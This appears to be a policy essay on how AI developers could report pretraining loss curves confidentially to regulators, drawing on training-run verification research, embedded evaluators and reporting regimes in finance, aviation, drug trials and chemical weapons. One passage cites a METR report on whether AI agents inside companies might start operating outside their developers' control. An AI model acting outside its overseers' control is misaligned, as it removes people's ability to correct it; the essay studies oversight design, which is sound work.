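Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* laid much of the groundwork for verifying large training runs. (Shavit is the Yo Shavit who later answered critics of Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI.) Under his plan, software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would track sales of AI chips so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run.

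To check a developer's records, an inspector can start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded training steps and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating even 1% of a run of 10^26 operations would take more than 5,000 A100 chips a week at full speed. An inspector would therefore check only short stretches, chosen after the developer had handed over its records.

Researchers have since tried to make such checks more reliable and do them with less computation. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud use the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a company claims that it trained on a certain batch of text immediately before saving a checkpoint, the model's loss on that batch should be unusually low at that checkpoint. An inspector can therefore test the claim without repeating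 the training.

Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so an honest repetition of a training run may not match the original exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh solved this for small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) by recording how the first chip rounded its results. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, with models of up to 117 million parameters.

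Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs of training, which let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its data or weights. But in a 2024 paper, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with only 10 million parameters. These methods are promising, but the experiments are far smaller than a frontier training run. For now, a regulator would do better to remeasure the loss of saved checkpoints and have people inspect the records.

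The regulator would still need to know that a company had reported every large run. The logs that Dean and Larsen designed for tracking compute would help, because an auditor could use them to find the large pretraining jobs and check that each had a matching loss report.

Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose their compute figures through a channel with penalties for misreporting. They think this would lead to a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false. It might not stop a conspiracy the leadership knew nothing about.

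### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could do much of this checking without taking sensitive files out of the building. They could choose which checkpoints to test, watch the measurement and compare the result with the figures on researchers' screens. They could also ask staff why the company had changed its tokenizer or training objective, since the reasons are hard to judge from a log.

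Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. One reason Anthropic gives for letting evaluators see information and report their conclusions is that some of it, such as training information, is too commercially sensitive to publish. This arrangement would suit loss reports, since an evaluator could confirm a figure without publishing it.

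Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model test too late, because some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before their release. Timing also matters for checking loss, since an evaluator who first visits shortly before release may find a base model that is months old. An evaluator already working inside the company could check the forecast, the readings during training and the final figure as they appear.

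Access varies between companies, though. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. A company that grants access voluntarily can also narrow it, perhaps when a figure becomes worrying.

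Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. They also need permission to share their findings. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Those terms protected the public from being misled, but they don't by themselves get a loss figure to a government. For confidential reporting to work, evaluators would need a right to give the regulator the figures they can't publish, along with any doubts about how the company produced them.

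## What would companies risk by reporting their loss curves?

A competitor that obtained a company's loss data could learn how fast the company's models are improving, how efficiently it trains them and what it plans to train next. The losses of released models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already published, reveal much less than a scaling law for a model that doesn't exist yet. Confidential reporting would keep unpublished loss data from competitors only if the regulator kept its files secure and the law stopped other people from demanding them.

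### What a competitor could work out

The trend from one model to the next shows when a company's pretraining improved and by how much. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found the break in OpenAI's trend within two days of its publication, and a rival's researchers could have done the same.

The trend can also reveal which products share a base model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built its first reasoning models without a better base model. In late 2024 this would have been useful to a competitor, because it was evidence that reinforcement learning could achieve so much on a base model the competitor might already be able to match. By November 2026 the whole industry knew this. Loss data therefore become less valuable to rivals as they age.

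Capability scores are a better guide to who is ahead than raw losses, because each company measures loss on its own code. Anthropic published AECI scores for its three unreleased models along with their losses, and 机器之心 gives them as 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI now knows that in November Anthropic had a model that scored almost seven points higher than the best one Anthropic sells. It can also infer that post-training probably accounts for most of Fable 5.2's 3.6-point lead over the unreleased August model, because the two had nearly the same loss.

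A training-run curve reveals more about methods. Loss drops when a developer lowers the learning rate near the end of a run, so the curve shows roughly when that began and how long it took. If the horizontal axis counts tokens, a competitor can see how much data the company used, and if it also gives dates, how many tokens the company's hardware processed each day.

The curve would also show when training went wrong. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model reports about 20 sudden spikes in the loss of the largest version. The researchers restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. A competitor with only the curve could have seen the spikes and perhaps the restarts, but would have had to guess at the remedy.

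A scaling-law fit is probably the most sensitive of the three. A competitor that saw the fits for a company's old and new methods could work out how much more efficient the new pretraining was, even without the test text. It wouldn't know how the company had done it, but it would have good reason to look, knowing that an improvement exists. If the gap between the fits grows with compute, the competitor would also learn that small experiments might miss the improvement. And if the company had extended the fit to its next run, the competitor could see how large that run would be and how good a model to expect.

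### What the companies have kept back

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It did include a scaling law for loss, but gave compute only as a multiple of GPT-4's. This hid less than it might seem to. If C is compute, C₀ is GPT-4's compute and x is the multiple C/C₀, then

L = E + aC^(−b) = E + (aC₀^(−b)) x^(−b)

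The floor E and the exponent b are the same in both versions, so a competitor could tell how quickly OpenAI's loss fell as compute increased, but not how much compute any model had used.

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in 2026 despite what competitors would learn from them, but he left out compute. Outsiders can therefore see that the models improved but not how much compute the improvement took.

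Anthropic was more guarded with METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR's list of what they saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

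Companies redact some other information less heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside the companies' control. The companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in it. The comparison suggests that companies are more protective of information about how quickly and efficiently they are improving their models, which is also what a regulator would want from loss data.

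The redactions have since led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic about them. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on 4 December that the missing material was "highly commercially sensitive" and the company could not provide it. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence. He asked for the full report on those terms by 11 December.

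Also on 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss trend. If Nathan Calvin is right that the full METR report contains loss figures, Anthropic released in December something it had treated as too sensitive in November. The figures may never have been very sensitive, or Anthropic may have released them because OpenAI had released its own first. Kaplan says he is "responding in kind", and a company loses less of its advantage by revealing its figures when its rival has just done so.

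The two publications therefore make it hard to argue that a model-to-model trend is too secret for a regulator to see, but they give little evidence about the other kinds of data. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose to publish when their losses were falling. A reporting rule would require figures even from a company whose pretraining had stalled. That company might be much less willing to share them, since the news could help competitors recruit its staff and win over its investors.

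### Would the law keep the figures secret?

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. EU law has a similar test. An unpublished scaling law would probably qualify. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published no longer qualify, but publishing them doesn't remove protection from the curves and forecasts the companies have kept private.

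A company can share a trade secret without losing its rights if the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency, the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no such duty loses the property right in it. Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality. An AI company that voluntarily sends its loss figures to an official without a written promise of confidentiality therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that reports them under a law requiring secrecy.

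The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from others. The Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner doesn't have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without authorisation.

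Because two leading companies now publish their losses, a journalist who requested a company's loss report could argue that the industry no longer "customarily" treats such figures as private. The company would answer that it publishes results for finished models but never its forecasts, which seems the stronger argument. A reporting law could avoid the dispute by expressly forbidding release of the reports.

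The exemption doesn't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, which can also seek it directly from the companies. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, including the full METR report. Once legislators had loss data, the company would depend on them to keep it confidential.

### Theft, and officials who change jobs

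Hackers could steal the reports even if they were legally protected. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system that companies use to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and took earnings results before they were published. The commission later said that people trading on the results had made at least $4.1 million. A forecast of an unusually good model could also be valuable to traders, competitors and foreign governments.

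Loss figures are also much easier to smuggle out than a model. A large model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them would take a long time if the company limits how fast data can leave its network. A forecast loss is three digits and a date, which somebody could memorise. A stolen forecast is less useful than stolen weights, though, because the thief still has to build a model before running it.

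A regulator's files would be more valuable than any one company's, because they would cover all the companies. If the regulator ran a shared test, it would have a ranking of unreleased base models that no company could compile alone. It should keep that ranking separate from ordinary correspondence, on machines with no internet connection.

Staff can also carry information to a competitor when they change jobs. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired the British research funding agency ARIA, announced that he was joining Anthropic. The House of Commons science and technology committee (2026) asked the government what prevented the sharing of commercially valuable information that ARIA had obtained through its funding and oversight. It did not accuse Clifford of sharing any. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied that Clifford had resigned but would stay until November,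 and would keep out of decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. Clifford also had to make sure that nothing he had learned as chair was used to Anthropic's advantage.

Such a rule is hard to enforce when the information is a number that someone remembers. A regulator could require staff who had seen forecasts to wait before joining an AI company. The wait could be fairly short, because a forecast loses most of its value once the company has released the model. But AI companies pay far more than governments, so even a short wait could make it harder to hire people who can interpret the data.

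### Unequal treatment by governments

A company might also worry about what the government would do with the figures. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. After White House officials spoke on the record to Axios, Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) argued that the real motive was an old political grudge. Techdirt is openly hostile to the decision, but even if it is wrong about the motive, a company that has lost access to its market this way has reason to be careful about what it gives officials.

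Loss curves are hard to interpret, so an official could use them to justify a decision made for other reasons. A sharp fall could mean a dangerous advance, a change in the training data or a leaked test set, and the official could stress whichever explanation supported that decision. A government could also favour a company by warning it about a competitor's forecast. Written rules about which readings lead to which questions, and a log of everyone who opened a company's file, would make unequal treatment easier to detect. Courts or legislators could then compare how the regulator had treated two companies with similar figures.

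### Would knowing who is ahead make companies race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions, but without that knowledge it might not think the risk worthwhile.

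The model is simple, and better information can also slow a race. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which helped justify building more missiles. Satellite photographs later showed the United States was ahead. An AI company that overestimated its competitors might similarly slow down if it learned the truth.

In both cases, the effect comes from what competitors know. They would learn a company's loss if it were published, but not if it were reported confidentially, unless the data leaked or the regulator's behaviour revealed it. If officials suddenly sent evaluators to one company, its competitors might guess that it had reported a very low forecast. Regular visits to every company would make any single visit less informative.

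Competition law matters mainly when companies share figures with one another. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, and OpenAI plans to develop common standards with other companies "with or without government support". American and European law can both prohibit competitors from exchanging sensitive information if doing so weakens competition. A forecast of the next model's loss may count as sensitive even though it isn't a price, because it reveals a company's product plans.

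Under antitrust guidance for health care that other industries also used, American officials would normally leave an information exchange between companies alone if it met certain conditions. A third party had to run it, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine figures from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, but frontier AI companies might have struggled to meet its conditions anyway because there are so few of them.

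Agreeing on a loss limit would be riskier still. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies that agreed to hold back their models would have a much better motive, but they would still be agreeing not to compete on technology. A company that reports to a regulator because the law requires it has made no agreement with its competitors, so this risk is small as long as the regulator doesn't pass the figures on.

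### Ways to reveal less

Companies could round their figures. The table shows what this would do to some of OpenAI's.

| Model | Published loss | To the nearest 0.02 | To the nearest 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

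Rounding losses to the nearest 0.02 preserves the large fall in 2026 but hides small differences, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 also hides the step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model, which a regulator would want to see. A fall of 0.02 took about eleven months at OpenAI's old pace but takes about seven weeks at its 2026 pace. Moderate rounding therefore does little harm to a warning system when progress is fast. It also gives a company little protection, because a thief would be most interested in the same large falls.

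Delaying the reports would protect companies better but quickly use up the warning time. In the example timeline given earlier, a regulator receives the forecast six months before staff start using the model, so a three-month delay would halve the warning. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall by 0.039 during those three months. It would make more sense to report to the regulator immediately and publish after a delay. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues recommend a similar division in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which covers reports on how companies use their own models. They intend the indicators of insider threats mainly for regulators and would leave them out of the public summary.

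Companies could keep the most sensitive material in-house by having inspectors read the scaling laws and training-run curves there and report only their conclusions. METR has shown that this can produce a useful warning. It read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), then published its conclusions without the underlying data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

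But METR was there by invitation. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would have less to fear from criticising companies and could take uncooperative ones to court.

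Companies could also report only when an alarm goes off, such as when a forecast falls well below the company's earlier trend. The regulator would then hold very little worth stealing. But the company would decide whether the alarm had gone off, and officials would have no earlier figures to compare with the first one they received.

Sealed records would help with both problems. Every month, each company would send the regulator a hash of its latest loss data but keep the data. If an alarm went off, or the regulator chose the company for a random check, the company would hand over the earlier records, and officials could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered them. The company would have to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. There are only a thousand possible losses between 0 and 1 with three decimal places, so without the random number a thief could hash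 them all in a moment and find the match.

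## How has confidential reporting worked in other industries?

Hedge funds, airlines, drug developers and chemical plants confidentially report information they would not publish, and most of it has stayed secret. Getting the recipients to use the information has been harder than keeping it secret. In 2025 a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people, even though the US aviation regulator had years of data on close calls there.

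### Form PF: confidential reports on hedge funds

US regulators used to collect little information from hedge funds, because only wealthy people could invest in them and lawmakers expected these investors to look after themselves. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR, 2016) explains that this changed after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Since 2012, firms that manage hedge funds and other private funds have filed a confidential report called Form PF with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026) puts the funds' net assets at more than $16 trillion.

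The firms describe each fund's size, strategy, borrowing, derivatives and types of investor, and the largest firms give more detail. Most file once a year. According to OFR's *Hedge Fund Monitor*, firms with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The SEC could therefore take five months to learn of a problem that begins on the first day of a quarter.

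In 2023 the SEC added a faster report for these firms' hedge funds with at least $500 million. The firm must report certain signs of trouble within 72 hours, such as the fund losing 20% of its value within ten business days, failing to meet a lender's demand for more collateral, or being unable to repay investors who want their money back.

In April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed to drop the urgent reports about collateral and repayments but keep the one about large losses, which would also have to describe the investment that contributed most. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026) notes that the proposal would settle whether firms must ever file in less than 72 hours. The agencies' *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026) estimates that a higher size threshold would free almost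 half of the firms from filing while still covering over 90% of the assets.

The CFTC and SEC had not decided on the proposal by the end of August, when they postponed an earlier expansion of Form PF until July 2027. Their *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) acknowledges that if markets run into trouble before then, the agencies will have to respond without the extra information.

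Within the SEC, only authorised staff who need the filings for their work can see them. The SEC also shares them with the CFTC, the Federal Reserve and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that looks for threats to the financial system. The law exempts the filings from freedom-of-information requests, and Congress must agree to keep them confidential before it can see them. The SEC publishes statistics based on the filings, but it combines, rounds or hides figures that could identify a firm, and the statistics are usually at least six months old.

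It is hard to tell how much Form PF has helped. SEC staff look for funds whose reported returns don't fit their strategies, and they say that some of these reviews have led to examinations and investigations. They don't describe the cases, because such work is usually secret, and their report is not an independent audit. But in *“PF” Stands for Please Fix* (2026), SEC commissioner Hester Peirce argues that the form produces a lot of expensive data without giving a useful view of what private funds do.

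When the pandemic disrupted markets in March 2020, the SEC and CFTC couldn't get a complete picture of trading in US government bonds because the form lumped too much of the funds' trading together. The agencies adopted a more detailed question in 2024 but now want to delete it. They have concluded that heavy trading is an imprecise sign of trouble, since some funds trade heavily in normal times, and that the figures are costly to compile for a fund that can make ten thousand trades in a day.

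Some risky investors don't have to file Form PF. Archegos, which collapsed in 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion, was exempt because it managed one family's fortune. A rule that required AI companies to report loss curves only above a compute threshold could likewise miss a strong model trained with less compute.

Regulators can misjudge a hedge fund's risk even when its filing is complete. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), an Office of Financial Research working paper, simulates portfolios of shares and options that look identical on the form and measures their actual risk. The risks varied widely, especially when the fund didn't report its value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. Pretraining loss has the same weakness, since GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but very different abilities.

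Loss would be easier to report than some of the figures on Form PF, because AI developers already measure it for their own research. Hedge funds complain that they have to calculate some Form PF figures only for the government. A five-month delay would be too long for loss data, though, because loss can fall a long way in that time at OpenAI's 2026 pace.

Publishing combined figures would also protect AI companies less than it protects fund managers, because there are fewer AI companies. The SEC can hide one firm's figures among those from the managers of more than 54,000 funds. But if a regulator published the average loss of two AI companies, each could work out the other's loss from its own.

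### Flight data and pilots' reports

An airliner records hundreds of measurements throughout a flight, including its speed, height and engine settings. Under a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines collect these data from routine flights and use software to find events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. One event may not mean much, but fifty at the same runway could point to a badly designed approach procedure.

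The airline analyses the data and shares combined trends with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. The analysts don't normally know who was flying. If they need to ask a crew what happened, a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, contacts the crew for them. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA can't use the data to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

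Many airlines also contribute to a larger pool of anonymous data, which the non-profit MITRE runs for the FAA. The pool can reveal problems too rare for any one airline to notice. But the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in a 2021 audit that the FAA still had work to do in using the data to predict risks, deciding which risks mattered most and telling people about them.

Instruments can't record why a pilot misunderstood an instruction, so the United States also has the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

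The FAA began collecting pilots' reports the next year, but many pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts read each report, remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They can warn the FAA or a manufacturer about an urgent hazard, but they can't order anyone to fix it.

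Pilots have a good reason to report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. If they do so within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty for an accidental violation, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is, because people choose whether to report.

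FOQA resembles reporting loss during a training run, because both use measurements that a company already makes, and trends matter more than single readings. It also supports the case for reporting without penalties, since pilots and airlines would share less if the FAA could use everything against them. A government could copy the split between NASA and the FAA by having a technical body hold the loss data and pass its concerns to an agency with the power to act.

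Anonymity would be much less useful for companies. So few companies develop frontier models that officials could often guess which one had sent a report, and they would need to know anyway to ask questions. Anonymity would work better for employees. A researcher who saw a company report an old model's loss instead of its newest model's could tell the technical body without giving their own name.

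### The FAA had the data before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. The helicopter's route passed close to the jet's approach path. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, published its findings in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. It found that the probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data, and to act on recommendations that would have reduced the risk.

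Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026) reports that the FAA had records of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft. "The data was in their own systems," said NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy. From voluntary safety reports and other FAA data, the NTSB had also found that helicopters near the airport set off collision-avoidance systems on airliners at least once a month between 2011 and 2024.

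The serious cases were a small share of all separation incidents, which the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* puts at more than 15,200 since 2021. The warning signs were spread across several databases, and nobody brought them together for the people who could change the route. The NTSB heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the control tower look bad.

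The FAA had no standard definition of a dangerously close encounter between aircraft, according to Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds*. Without one, officials had no consistent count to track and no threshold that required action. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to write a definition and publish a database of the encounters that meet it.

But better statistics might not have been enough. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* describes how local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns about known danger areas, and the FAA didn't act on their recommendations. After the crash, the NTSB had the job of deciding what to recommend based on the data, and it took only six weeks to call for the FAA to close part of the route whenever aircraft were using certain runways.

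People can also respond to an alarm without removing the danger. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes a conflict alert that sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. The crew said, as they had earlier, that they could see it and would keep clear, and the controller accepted this. Pilots had so often kept clear in this way that the controller had come to expect it, but this crew may have been looking at a different aircraft.

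A regulator could fall into the same habit with loss reports. Suppose a company reports a sharp fall in pretraining loss, officials ask whether its safeguards are adequate, and the company says yes. After this has happened five times without harm, officials may barely scrutinize the sixth answer. They would do better to ask for something they can check, such as the results of a particular evaluation.

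### Committees that watch clinical trials

In many drug trials, patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which they received. This prevents expectations from influencing the results, but the doctors also can't tell if the drug is killing people. A data monitoring committee, usually made up of several independent doctors and at least one statistician, can tell because it sees results for each group while the trial is still running.

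The committee meets at planned times, for example every six months or after a certain number of deaths. A statistician independent of the company sponsoring the trial prepares the committee's confidential report. The sponsor normally sees only combined results for all patients. After each meeting, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, usually without revealing the figures. The sponsor makes the final decision, but it would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics boards if it ignored a warning.

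The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the committee needs to see actual harm, not only a proxy for it. Doctors widely prescribed two of the drugs in this trial, encainide and flecainide, to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which can be fatal. In 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs early. Although the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died by the final count, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

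Committees also need a rule for deciding when a difference is large enough to act on. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the committee checks the results five times, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. (It would be 23% if the checks were independent, but each includes the earlier data.) A common solution, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979, is to demand stronger evidence at the beginning. For the kth of five equally spaced checks, the threshold is

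z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

where z is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error.

| Check | Share of the data available | Threshold for z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 |

This keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Committees treat such thresholds as guides and also consider side effects and evidence from other trials.

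A regulator would face the same problem with loss readings. If five companies each reported once a month, and each reading had a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, officials should expect three false alarms a year. They could tolerate this if an alarm led only to questions, but they would need stronger evidence to stop a training run.

Disclosing early results can do damage. In 2015 the drug company Orexigen revealed interim results from a trial of its obesity drug Contrave. When a quarter of the planned data was in, 35 patients on the drug had suffered a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 59 on a placebo. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so most of the apparent benefit had vanished. The trial's leaders ended it early, partly because the disclosure had compromised it. Loss readings taken halfway through training are similarly easy to misread, and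 an AI company might be tempted to reveal a flattering one to investors.

It would make no sense to keep loss data from an AI company the way trial data is kept from a sponsor, because the company has to measure loss to train the model. A trial also has a placebo group, which shows the committee what would have happened without the drug. The nearest equivalent for loss is the company's own forecast of it, which is a much weaker comparison. A trial committee also counts deaths, but a regulator tracking loss would see only a proxy, as doctors did when they watched their patients' heartbeats.

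### Industrial secrets under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and also regulates ordinary factories that handle chemicals that could be used to make them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. Factories that handle such chemicals above certain amounts must report to their government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

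For many of these chemicals, governments declare what factories did in the past year and what they plan to do in the next. The plans are due at least 60 days before the year begins. If a factory later plans something extra, the government must declare it at least five days in advance. An AI company could similarly submit a regular forecast of its training runs and update it whenever its plans changed.

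Inspectors then visit some of the factories to check the declarations. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex limits what information they may ask for and what the OPCW may do with it. A government can point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors' report should contain only facts relevant to compliance. OPCW staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

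If someone breaks these rules, the OPCW's director-general investigates and can discipline staff, and a special commission can settle disputes between governments and the organisation. But the OPCW isn't liable for breaches by its own staff, so a company whose secret leaked might struggle to recover its losses.

In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next door. In 2020 an OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations over the investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. That case didn't involve a factory's trade secrets, but it shows that a secrecy agreement may not stop someone who thinks the public ought to know. An official who believed that an AI company was close to a dangerous advance might feel the same way.

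The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best on weapons that governments declare. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but its declaration was incomplete. In 2017, a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

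Members can request a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere if they suspect another member of cheating, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Such a request would be a public accusation, and a search that found nothing could embarrass the country that requested it. A regulator with the power to inspect undeclared training runs might hesitate for the same reasons, especially if it had never used the power before. Random inspections would be easier to order because they don't imply wrongdoing.

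Chemical inspectors also have an easier task than inspectors of loss curves would. They can analyse a sample for a banned substance without learning how the factory makes its legal products. No level of loss is banned, and the loss figure is itself a secret. An AI regulator could come closest to this kind of inspection by reading forecasts on site, as described earlier.

### What makes a confidential report useful?

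A regulator can compare reports only if companies use the same definitions, but companies find it easier to report figures they already have. For Form PF, a confidential report on hedge funds, the government wanted funds to sort their investments into more than a thousand official industry categories, which few funds otherwise use. The SEC and CFTC now propose to let firms use about twenty broader categories if they prefer. That would save work but make the filings harder to compare. Loss reports involve a similar choice between a company's own measurements and a shared test.

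Regulators also need people who understand the reports. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Division Overseeing Private Credit Firms Lost 24% of Staff* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office review, which found that some of the people who left the SEC had knowledge nobody else there had. The division that lost 24% of its staff also compiles the Form PF statistics. A team reading loss curves might have only a handful of members, so it could struggle if two of them took jobs at AI companies. Software can help sort the reports, and the FAA already uses AI to go through pilots' reports. But the NTSB's chief data scientist, Loren Groff, told the board that people still need to understand what the reports mean when taken together.

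Legal protection has to shield those who report from punishment, as well as keep their reports secret. NASA's system attracts reports because pilots can admit a mistake without being punished. A regulator can still penalise companies that fail to report. In 2018 the SEC settled cases against 13 firms that had repeatedly failed to file Form PF. An AI regulator could likewise penalise companies for missing or false reports without penalising them for reporting a low loss.

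In their 2024 proposal for AI reporting, Kolt and colleagues write that before a government body receives companies' reports, it needs good information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They propose sharing details of current and planned training runs only with government. Legal authority alone isn't enough, since the FAA had the authority to move the helicopter route.

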